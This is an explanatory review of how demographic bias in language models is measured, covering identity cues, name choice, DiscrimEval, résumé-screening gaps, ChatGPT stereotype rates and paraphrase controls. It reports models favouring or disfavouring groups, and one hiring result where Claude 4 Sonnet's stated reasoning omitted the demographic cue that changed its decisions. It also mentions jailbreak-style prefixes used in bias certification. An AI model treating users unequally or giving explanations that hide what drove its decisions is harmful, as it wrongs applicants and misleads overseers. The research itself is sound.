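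A prompt with no identity term isn't necessarily neutral. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to infer the user's race from prompts that gave no sign of it. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B answered "White" for nearly all of them, while GPT-5.2 defaulted to "Unknown". For the first two models, comparing a prompt that mentions a Black user with one that mentions no race may amount to comparing a Black user with a White one.

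### Stating the identity outright

A tester can also state the user's identity explicitly by adding a sentence such as "I am a Black person". When Tonneau and colleagues added a note that the user was Black, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified the user's race correctly more than 99% of the time, but OLMo 2 did so only 65% of the time.

Identity terms are difficult to swap because people state some identities much more often than others. American texts tend to use "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman, and they mention race more often when a person is not White. Linguists use the term "markedness" for this pattern of labeling groups other than the default one. As a result, "I am a White person" is a stranger sentence than "I am a Black person", even though they differ by only one word.

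The same problem affects templates, which are sentences with a slot for an identity term. Templates make it easy to produce many pairs. Huang and colleagues wrote ten templates for each attribute, so ten country names gave them 100 prompts. They sampled 1,000 continuations of each prompt. They acknowledged that such sentences can lack context.

In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2026), Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues filled templates such as "It was a splendid show of {race} heritage" with six racial groups. Language models classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. On one set of templates, most models wrongly labelled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences mentioned White people than on average across the groups. Several models showed a similar but smaller effect for sentences about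 African Americans. The effect for White people also appeared, less strongly, in two other sets of templates, and it persisted when the researchers prompted the models directly instead of training them for the task.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are prejudiced against White people. They suspect that explicit mentions of "White" are unusual in the training text and that this distorts the result. Sentences about heterosexual people and men, whose identities also usually go unstated, produced similar patterns. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, and the researchers note that a proper test would probably require training a model from scratch on text that consistently states these identities. None of their models had more than 13 billion parameters. The problem may be shrinking, since the average spread between groups in false negative labels was 0.207 for Llama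 2 13B but 0.020 for the newer Llama 3 8B. The researchers suggest testing "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO", although "a CEO" probably refers to a mixture of people.

The wording around the slot also affects results. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), researchers reworded templates without changing their content, and 33% of the reworded templates led to a different finding about gender bias in sentiment analysis. Drawing attention to gender can also affect the output. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models used singular "they" more often and "he" less often when a prompt looked like a test.

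### Swapping names

Names signal identity without stating it. In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal, according to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). Many tests of language models use names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment.

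However, those names can suggest social status or birthplace as well as race. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers to rate 30 names, many of them from the 2004 experiment. The volunteers always recognised the intended race, but they also judged Black-coded names to be of lower social status in 56% of ratings, and never did so for White-coded names. In 95% of ratings, they assumed that a person with a Hispanic-coded name was born abroad, so Morla and colleagues do not treat results for those names as effects of race. Ten volunteers are a small sample, but data on mothers' education also suggest that the names differ in social status. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) uses these data to classify names from the 2004 list, and places 11 of 18 names from one racial group in the highest education band, but none of the 14 from the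 other.

The age a name suggests and its popularity also matter. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a blank, and collected 300,000 responses. Gender influenced the choice most, followed by age, popularity and, last, race. If one version of a prompt has an old-fashioned name and the other a fashionable one, a difference in output may have little to do with race.

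Researchers therefore have to choose which names to use. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used the 200 names most distinctive of each group according to a text-embedding model, which represents words as lists of numbers. These names should signal race strongly, but choosing them this way doesn't equalise social class. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) started with 533 full names that people had rated and kept 84 with complete ratings and a clear racial association. It then used the five names in each race and gender group that were closest to average in perceived competence and hard work. Average ratings on these traits differed between races by at most 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The names were matched only on those two traits, so they could still differ in the social class and age they suggest.

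A model may also fail to infer the group that a name is meant to signal. Tonneau and colleagues used the names most strongly associated with each group, yet Llama 3.1 inferred that users with Black-associated names were Black in only 5% to 11% of cases, depending on the list of names, and GPT-5.2 did so in 9% to 36%. The race that a model inferred generally predicted its answers better than the race the name was meant to signal. A small difference in answers between names may therefore mean only that the model did not infer the intended race. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) also raises this possibility.

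### Changing the stored user name

Some chatbots remember a user's name between conversations. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI changed only this stored name, not the user's message, which avoids the grammar problems and the need for templates. It also let them use real requests. One user asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the mix of educational and engineering projects varied with the name.

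The method works only for the first message in a conversation, because if the chatbot's first reply changes, the user might have written something different next, and nobody knows what. It also misses any bias that arises from how people write or what they ask about, since both versions of the prompt contain the same message. A stored name still carries the same mixture of signals as any other name.

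### Do different signals give the same result?

Tonneau and colleagues compared several identity signals using 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, salary or legal advice. They gave the models a stored name, an explicit note about the user, or an earlier conversation with a member of the group. They also translated prompts into African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

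In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two signals of race produced gaps in opposite directions, one favouring Black users and the other White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Testing only one signal would have given the opposite direction from the majority of signals in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

This is partly because the signals change other features of the prompt. Adding an earlier conversation makes the prompt longer, and using dialect changes its grammar. The type of signal explained 45% of the variation in the prompts' reading level, and reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several signals that people really use and reporting a separate result for each.

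## How large are the differences that have been measured?

Published measurements range from a harmful stereotype in fewer than one in a thousand pairs of chatbot replies to a gap of 12 percentage points in interview rates. These figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Some researchers score the tone of free text, some record the probability of a yes-or-no decision, and others count stereotypes. The direction of the gaps also varies. Models suggested lower salaries to women, but favoured women in two studies of decisions about people.

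### The tone of generated text

In an early measurement in 2019, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind gave GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the words "My friend is a baker, and we" and sampled 1,000 continuations. They did the same for an accountant, then scored every continuation with Google's sentiment classifier. The text about bakers tended to be more positive, and the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means that the share of continuations scoring above a threshold differed by 13 percentage points, averaged over all possible thresholds.

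Two finite samples from the same distribution nearly always differ a little. If the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, two such samples of 1,000 scores would be about 0.014 apart on average, so chance explains little of the 0.13.

Huang and colleagues went on to test two models of their own, one trained on news articles and the other on Wikipedia. They varied 29 occupations, 10 countries, and 17 female and 17 male first names. To summarise so many comparisons, they defined two metrics. Write P(m, a) for the distribution of sentiment scores when template m contains term a. The individual metric is the average distance over all templates and all pairs of terms:

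I = average of W₁(P(m, a), P(m, a′)).

The 29 occupations form 406 pairs, so with ten templates this is an average of 4,060 distances. The group metric first pools all the continuations for a group, P(a), and compares them with the continuations for every group together, P(all):

G = average over groups of W₁(P(a), P(all)).

Pooling scores across templates can hide differences. Suppose one template always scores 0.8 for women and 0.4 for men, and a second does the opposite. The individual metric is 0.4, but the group metric is zero because each group gets 0.8 half the time and 0.4 the other half.

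A sentiment classifier may itself be biased, and could score a sentence higher just because it contains the word "baker". Huang and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements with two other classifiers. One counts positive and negative opinion words, and the other uses the language model BERT. The word-counting classifier is less accurate (69.6% against 92.7% on a standard test), but it has no learned associations with occupations or countries.

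People also rated 50 continuations of each of four prompts. The distance was 0.333 between "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you", and 0.291 between "Libya is" and "Iceland is". Chance alone would produce a distance of roughly 0.06 with samples this small, so both distances are large, although the one between the countries could partly reflect real events in the news. The ratings served as a baseline for a training method that reduced both distances.

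### Yes-or-no decisions

A refused loan harms the applicant in a way that a difference in tone may not. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested 70 scenarios in which a decision-maker asks a model for a yes or no. The scenarios in this dataset, called DiscrimEval, range from granting a visa or a mortgage to going on a date. In one, a firm asks whether to offer an accountant a job, given that she has a strong academic record but only a few years of experience.

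A language model wrote 96 templates, and the researchers kept 70. They removed those that mentioned children, for example, to avoid phrases such as "a 90-year-old child". Each remaining template has slots for age, gender and race, filled from nine ages between 20 and 100, three genders and five races, which gives 135 versions of every scenario and 9,450 prompts in total. A second set of prompts states only the age and uses a name to signal race and gender.

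This is a forced-choice test, so the researchers could read the result directly from the next-token distribution. They rescaled the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1, then converted the probability of "yes", p, into log-odds:

log-odds = ln [p / (1 − p)].

Tamkin and colleagues used a regression to estimate how far each age, gender and race shifted the log-odds, compared with a 60-year-old white man. They call this shift the discrimination score. A score of zero means no difference, and a positive score means the model favours the group.

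The effect of a given score on applicants depends on how likely approval already was. A score of +1 raises a 50% chance of approval to 73%, which means 23 more approvals per hundred applications, but it raises a 95% chance only to 98%, which means 3 more. Tamkin and colleagues chose log-odds because a difference in plain probabilities can only be small when a model approves almost everyone.

Claude 2.0, the model tested, was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people of every race other than white, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. Eloundou and colleagues estimated the score for women from a chart in the paper at roughly 0.3, which they describe as a 34% advantage. This is an increase in the odds, so a 50% chance of approval would rise to about 57%.

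The advantages by race and for non-binary people were larger when the prompt stated these identities than when a name implied them. When names were used, the effect for Black people was not statistically significant. The effect of names would be weaker if the model often failed to infer race from them, as Tonneau and colleagues later found with other models.

The pattern held across most scenarios. Claude 2.0 nearly always favoured Black people over white people, and older people nearly always did about the same as younger ones or worse. The pattern also held across six rewrites of the prompts, including one full of typing errors and one with a list of pros and cons. Emotional phrases such as "I really just want to make the right call here" widened the gaps, and a formal bulleted list narrowed them.

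Tamkin and colleagues speculate about why the gaps favour women and non-white people. The people who rated answers during the model's training may have had different preferences from the median American voter. The model may also have overgeneralised from training examples meant to counteract racism and sexism.

Human raters gave high marks to 98% of the prompts they saw, but those prompts covered only 29 of the 70 scenarios, as *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Two of the scenarios ask whether to block a telemarketer's calls and whether to suspend an account permanently. In both, "no" is the better outcome for the person concerned, so a positive score means worse treatment. These two scenarios cannot account for the overall pattern, but anyone who reuses the dataset should remove them.

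### Hiring with realistic details

Tamkin and colleagues also found that adding a sentence or two to the prompt could remove most of the gap. When they told Claude 2.0 that the law forbids discrimination, or told it to ignore demographic details, the average score fell to about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance of approval to 54%.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this result holds in a more realistic setting. They took real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the candidate's name to signal race and gender, and asked the model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and they averaged the results over all four.

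With a plain prompt, the instructions kept the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates to about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models in the main comparison. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest average gap in the study was 12 points, and individual combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15.

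These gaps are about as large as the one in DiscrimEval, since a score of 0.3 corresponds to 7 points at a 50% approval rate. Whenever a gap appeared, it was also in the same direction, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but when they deleted those phrases and retested the three commercial models, gaps of similar size remained.

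The answer format also affected the size of the gap. The gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared when the commercial models had to reply with only "yes" or "no". The gap disappeared when the models first wrote out their reasoning, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. The same model can therefore give different results in forced-choice and longer-answer tests, and neither format is always safer.

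In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when only the demographic signal changed, and the model's written reasoning contained no mention of race or gender. An employer would have had to compare decisions across the two versions of the résumés to find the gap, because the individual explanations contained only ordinary comments about experience and skills.

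A gap can appear even without names. In a further test, Karvonen and Marks removed identifying details and added a line about membership of the alumni technology network of either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. Universities also differ in prestige and other ways, so this test alone doesn't show that race was the cause. As further evidence that it was, the gap shrank considerably when Karvonen and Marks suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using different data.

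Their prompts still lacked the detailed job descriptions that recruiters normally supply. A few lines about a company changed the result, so a job description might change it again, in either direction.

### Stereotypes in chat

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for help with their own résumé than to use it to screen job applicants. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI call fairness towards the person asking "first-person fairness". Their study covered six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and 1.1 million distinct prompts from ChatGPT subscribers. They varied only the user's stored first name. They sorted prompts into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. These tasks cover about 30% of all requests, so they also sampled prompts at random from the whole range.

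The main measurement counts pairs of replies that would reinforce a harmful stereotype. When the request was for "ECE" projects, for example, a pair would count if a woman received ideas for early childhood education and a man received ideas for electrical engineering. Another model, GPT-4o, judged each pair using the request and both replies, without information about which group had received which reply. It had to decide whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. In an earlier version, the researchers told GPT-4o who had received each reply. It then classified nearly every difference as harmful, and often did so again when they swapped the group labels.

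Random variation will produce some stereotyped pairs even if the model ignores names. Suppose that half the replies suggest education projects and half suggest engineering, whatever the user's name is. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering. In another 25% it will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the second rate from the first:

net rate = P(stereotype) − P(reverse stereotype).

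Here the net rate is zero, as it should be. In general, let p be the probability that a woman receives an education reply and q the probability that a man does. With independent replies, the net rate is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

Random variation cancels exactly in the net rate, leaving the difference between the two probabilities, p and q. If p is 60% and q is 40%, the stereotype appears in 36% of pairs and its reverse in 16%, so the net rate is 20%. When there are only two kinds of reply, the net rate is the same quantity as a gap in approval or interview rates.

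On a random sample of English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in all six models. Open-ended tasks had the highest rates, especially "write a story", where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates were several times higher before the models went through reinforcement learning, the last stage of training.

The risk on some requests can be well above 0.1% even when the average is below it, because many requests leave little room for a stereotype. GPT-4o mini answered the prompt "What is 44:4" identically for Melissa and Anthony. If a model had a gap of 10 percentage points on 1% of requests and none on the rest, its average would be 0.1%. Separating the results by task reduces this problem, but a task such as "write a story" still combines many different requests.

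ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory feature or from custom instructions that the user writes. In GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were about twice as high with memory as with custom instructions, although the ranking of tasks was nearly the same. When the study appeared, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

All these rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement, so the researchers compared it with people's ratings of replies to public prompts. They used a sample of 50 pairs for gender and ran similar studies for race, always with white-sounding names as the comparison.

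| Stereotype | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 41.8% |

Agreement on direction is a rough measure, because a score close to zero can fall on either side by chance. Even so, the correlation for Hispanic names is weak. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge instead, the correlation rose to 0.69 for Hispanic names and fell slightly for gender, to 0.82.

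GPT-4o, which served as the judge, generally found fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The lower rates for race could mean that the chatbots treated racial groups more equally, or that GPT-4o missed stereotypes that people would have noticed.

Eloundou and colleagues also looked for differences that are not necessarily harmful. GPT-4o rated the accuracy, clarity and overall quality of GPT-4o mini's replies, and its ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race. When asked which of two replies used simpler language, it chose the reply to the female name 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When asked which of two stories was more likely to use female pronouns for the main character, it chose the one written for the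 female name 52.7% of the time. With tens of thousands of prompts, shifts this small are statistically significant, but no individual user could notice them. GPT-4o's ratings of simple language also correlated only 0.48 with people's ratings, so the researchers present these results mainly as a demonstration of the method.

OpenAI has since made the test part of its routine evaluation of new models. The system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's report on the model's capabilities and risks, includes a first-person fairness evaluation in its section on bias.

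### Confidence and warmth in advice

Two replies can contain the same advice and still differ in how confident or encouraging they sound. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences using 30 requests for career advice. They put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each request, covering eight identities that combined two ages, two genders and two places of birth (the United States or abroad). GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B answered each version once, in a fixed format of about 150 words.

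Neither model refused any request. The researchers counted hedges, words such as "might" and "perhaps", and scored each reply for sentiment. GPT-4 hedged most with younger men, averaging 0.73 for those born in the United States and 0.77 for immigrants, and least with older women born in the United States, averaging 0.40. Llama's replies were least positive for older immigrant women, with an average sentiment of 0.55, compared with 0.75 for younger immigrant men.

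The difference in hedging is small in practice. If the figures are hedges per 100 words, as the paper defines them, younger men saw one extra "might" or "could" in about every two replies. However, all the averages are multiples of one thirtieth, as they would be if they were raw counts averaged over 30 replies. In that case, the difference is one extra hedge in every three replies.

The statistical evidence is also weak. There are 28 ways to pair eight identities, so two models and two measures (sentiment and hedging) give 112 comparisons. If identity had no effect, five or six comparisons would be expected to have p-values below the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. The paper's tables of the largest gaps contain three (0.012, 0.033 and 0.047), and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. They describe their findings as hypotheses for further research.

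The study also collected only one reply to each version, so it could not measure how much the replies vary by chance. The design is still useful, because counting only refusals would have shown no difference between the versions.

### Bounds on the probability of bias

These results are all estimates from samples of prompts, and Karvonen and Marks showed how much a few lines of context can change such estimates. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) try to make a firmer statement about a whole distribution of prompts. They add the same randomly chosen prefix to every prompt in a set that differs only in the demographic group. The prefix might be a string of random tokens or a variation on a jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's safeguards. A detector then checks the model's responses to the set for bias.

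Repeating this with many random prefixes gives a certificate, which consists of a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the responses are unbiased, at a stated level of confidence. For example, if 48 of 50 random prefixes lead to unbiased responses, the Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact method for proportions, puts the true probability between 86.3% and 99.5% with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the draws are independent but requires no knowledge of how the model works.

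Certifying very low rates of bias takes many more draws. If none of 50 responses is biased, an auditor can conclude only that the probability of bias is below about 7%. To certify a rate below 0.1%, the level Eloundou and colleagues reported for gender stereotypes, the auditor would need nearly 3,700 draws with no biased results.

The bound applies to the chosen set of prompts, with prefixes drawn from the chosen distribution. It does not limit how biased the responses could be with a particular prefix, such as one that an attacker has selected because it produces biased responses. It also does not cover the requests that users send, unless the auditor draws the prompts from those requests. The bound also depends on the detector, because a biased response that the detector misses is counted as unbiased.

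## Is a measured difference due to identity or to rewording?

Changing an identity term also changes the wording of a prompt, and new wording can change a language model's answer regardless of its meaning. Yang and colleagues measured this effect with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medical cases. They chose 919 diagnostic questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference and gave them to a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the gender terms changed 14.9% of the answers, while rewording one sentence and leaving gender the same changed 14.1%.

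Yang and colleagues argue that to attribute changed answers to gender bias, a study must show that the output changes more after a gender swap than after a paraphrase that alters the same share of the text. Most earlier studies lacked this control. Without it, the roughly 137 answers that changed after the gender swap could easily have been blamed on gender bias.

### One attribute, many wordings

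The assumption that fails here is what epidemiologists call treatment variation irrelevance. It requires a treatment to have the same effect on a person however that person comes to receive it. The epidemiology paper *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that if versions of a treatment have different effects, a person has several possible outcomes under what looks like one treatment. The treatment then has no single effect on that person.

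A medical prompt can express a patient's gender through labels, pronouns and names, and these can have different effects. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate the urgency of emergency cases. When they changed both name and gender, Gemini 3 Flash gave the less urgent rating to the female version 1.34 times as often as to the male version. When they changed gender but kept the name, the ratio was 1.00. With DeepSeek-V3.1, changing gender alone produced a ratio of 1.57.

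Yang and colleagues accept that replacing "male" with "female" in a particular prompt is a definite change with an observable effect on the output. They object to attributing that effect to gender. Testers could justify the attribution by showing that the effect is stable across many wordings, which is the purpose of using several identity signals, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend. Yang and colleagues instead estimate how much of the effect rewording alone could produce. Even if the effect varies with wording, the result isn't necessarily wrong, because the epidemiologists VanderWeele and Hernán describe settings in which researchers can ignore different versions of a treatment and still draw correct conclusions.

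### The paraphrase test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the size of the identity change. This is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of tokens in the original prompt.
2. Have a language model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original while changing the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.
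3. For each prompt i, calculate Δᵢ = D(original, swapped) − D(original, paraphrased), where D is the JSD or KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the answer options.
4. Test whether the average Δᵢ is greater than zero, using a one-sided paired t-test.

The test statistic is t = mean(Δ) / (s / √n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of prompts. Pairing makes each prompt its own control, so it doesn't matter that some prompts are more sensitive than others.

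One of the prompts comes from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. It has 58 tokens, and swapping her gender changes one of them, or 1.7%. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "somewhat intense ache".

The paraphrase and the identity swap need to be similar in size because larger paraphrases change more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a large paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless.

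JSD and KL divergence measure the size of a change but not its direction. If researchers expect a particular direction, they can use a regression. Let yᵢ be the log-odds of an answer, and let dᵢ be +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for the reverse. Then

yᵢ(swapped) − yᵢ(paraphrased) = β dᵢ + error.

With equal numbers of swaps in each direction, the estimate of β is half the difference between the average changes in the two directions. If rewording causes the same shift in both directions, that shift cancels out.

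### What remained after the control

Yang and colleagues applied the test to MedPerturb, a set of 100 medical vignettes. Its creators had reported that gender and writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient's care. The researchers swapped the gender terms, removed them, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or made the language more colourful. They compared each change with a paraphrase on five measures: flip rate, JSD, KL divergence and two measures of agreement between paired answers.

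Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, all of them for colourful language with the smaller model. None of the 60 gender tests was significant. The 120 tests amount to fewer than 120 independent results, because all five measures describe the same 24 combinations of change, question and model.

On DiscrimEval, the same two models favoured the same groups as Claude 2.0 had. The 70B model favoured Black people over white people by 1.0 log-odds, the largest gap. But none of the 14 differences between a demographic group and the white, 60-year-old male reference was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

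Occupational biographies gave a different result. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were given 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and had to choose each person's profession. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, but it changed the answer less than one percentage point more often than paraphrasing did. The models usually gave one profession such a high probability that the shift didn't change the answer. If the log-odds fall from 15 to 14.5, the probability of "professor" is still above 99.999%. Starting from 50%, the same shift would lower the probability to 38%.

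A separate set of 1,724 biographies shows how much the choice of measure matters. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Measure | Effect of swapping gender, relative to a paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.3 percentage points more flips | 0.093 |
| JSD | 0.004 higher | 0.00002 |
| Regression | 0.55 lower log-odds of "professor" after a swap to female | below 10⁻²⁰ |

An auditor who looked only at flips would have found no significant bias. The JSD detects an effect of gender beyond rewording, but only the regression shows that this effect works against women in the choice between professor and nurse.

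### Equal size, different direction

The DiscrimEval result is weaker evidence against bias than it appears, because Yang and colleagues used only tests that ignore the direction of a change. Suppose each of 70 loan applications has a 50% chance of approval. Changing the applicant's identity raises the log-odds by 0.5 every time, which brings the chance to 62%. Paraphrasing raises the log-odds by 0.5 in half the applications and lowers them by 0.5 in the rest. All the shifts are the same size, so the JSD is the same for both changes and the paired test finds no difference between them. However, the identity change raises the average chance of approval by 12 percentage points, while paraphrasing leaves it at 50%.

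The problem remains when the shifts vary. Suppose a paraphrase shifts the log-odds by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the identity change shifts them by a random amount with mean 0.5 and the same standard deviation. Over 70 applications, a paired test on the signed shifts has an expected t of about 3.0, above the 1.67 needed for significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. For small shifts, the JSD is roughly proportional to the square of the change in log-odds, and a paired test on the squares has an expected t of only 0.9.

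In simulations by Yang and colleagues, JSD and KL divergence detected far more effects than the flip rate did. But the simulated identity effects were random shifts that averaged zero, so the simulations don't show how well either divergence would detect a consistent advantage for one group.

The same caution applies to *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which found that demographic changes flipped an average of 2.2% of decisions across 11 models. The paper counts flip rates of up to 5% as noise, but 2.2% would still matter if nearly all the flips hurt the same group. Instability alone should produce about as many changes in each direction. In *EQUITRIAGE*, the model with the most flips, Nemotron-3-Super, changed its urgency rating in 43.8% of pairs, but the changes went against men only slightly more often than against women. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent rating to the female version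 more than twice as often as to the male version when both name and gender changed, which is much stronger evidence of gender bias.

Paraphrases can also push answers in one direction. Yang and colleagues repeated the Q-Pain experiment, in which GPT-2 Large decided whether to treat patients' pain. After correction, the probability of refusing treatment differed significantly in 5 of 28 comparisons between race and gender groups, and in 18 of 28 comparisons between an original prompt and its paraphrase. The signed effect of an identity change therefore needs to be compared with the signed effect of paraphrasing, which may not average zero.

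### Is the control too strict?

A paraphrase is a fair control only if it keeps the meaning. "Fairly intense" arguably describes a worse pain than "somewhat intense", and a doctor might reasonably respond to the difference. Changing the same number of tokens doesn't make two edits equally important, and a word that describes a symptom may matter more to a diagnosis than the patient's gender. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that changes of meaning make the baseline too large, so that a real identity effect has to be larger to be detected.

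They also tried a simpler control, which leaves the original text intact and adds the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." The gender changes in MedPerturb still had no significant effect, so altered symptom descriptions can't be the only reason for that result. Many of the style changes became significant, but they alter far more text than one added sentence.

Small samples are a more serious limitation. DiscrimEval has 70 scenarios and MedPerturb has 100 vignettes. Even with 919 MedQA questions, the p-value of 0.27 for the difference in flip rates implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2 percentage points fewer flips after a gender swap than after a paraphrase to 3 points more. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, did change its answers more often after a gender swap (7.4%) than after a paraphrase (6.0%, p = 0.038), a difference of about 13 questions.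 It was less sensitive to wording in general, which makes an identity effect easier to detect.

As a check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped 87% of the time with the smaller Llama model and 96% with the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. The test can therefore detect a very large effect, but this is only weak evidence that it can detect a modest one.

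Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test. Researchers decide how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything that large. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, did this with the Q-Pain cases and six cases of their own. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was significant after correction. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, they could rule out average differences of more than one point. Their opioid results were much less certain, since in a smaller study in the same paper they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in prescribing decisions.

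Young and Matthews's audit is the closest thing to a replication of the Q-Pain result in newer models, although it compares identity changes with repeated sampling instead of paraphrases. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The white male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses in one configuration and 93% in another. Young and Matthews also cite *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which found that none of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, and that switching between rating and ranking applicants had about as large an effect as changing their names.

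### Sampling noise is a separate problem

Sampling noise comes from drawing tokens at random, whereas rewording a prompt changes the token probabilities. Reading the next-token probabilities directly therefore removes sampling noise from a forced-choice test, but not the effect of wording.

Yang and colleagues used MedPerturb to test whether differences exceeded sampling noise and the effect of a paraphrase. They sampled ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each changed version. Then they shuffled the 20 answers between the two versions 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the real one. Of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 exceeded sampling noise, including the gender swap on two of the three questions with the 70B model. Twelve of the 14 showed no significant effect beyond that of a paraphrase. The paraphrase test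 is more demanding and uses different measures, which may explain some of the drop.

*Bias in the Tails* (2026) used a similar noise control for summaries of résumés. It measured the overlap in vocabulary between summaries for different names generated with the same random seed, and between summaries for the same name generated with different seeds. Changing the name reduced the overlap slightly more than changing the seed did. Names therefore had an effect beyond sampling noise, but the comparison can't show whether changing an unrelated word would have done the same.

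Giving both arms the same random noise makes the comparison more precise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, developed this method to compare two models on the same prompt, but the arithmetic also works for one model and two prompts. Let R and R′ be 1 if the respective arm gives a particular answer and 0 otherwise. Then

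Var(R − R′) with independent noise = Var(R − R′) with shared noise + 2 Cov(R, R′) with shared noise.

If the same noise tends to produce the same answer in both arms, the covariance is positive, so sharing noise reduces the variance. With the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 from the salary example, the variance falls from 0.175 to 0.09, and a tester would need about half as many samples for the same precision. In experiments, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples when the two models were similar, but almost as many as without shared noise when the models were very different.

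Using the same sampling noise for both outputs doesn't remove a model's sensitivity to wording. When Chatzi and colleagues kept the noise fixed and changed the name of Captain Lyra's ship, or deleted the word "trusty" before "ship", the rest of the story still changed. A careful test therefore needs to control for both sampling noise and wording.

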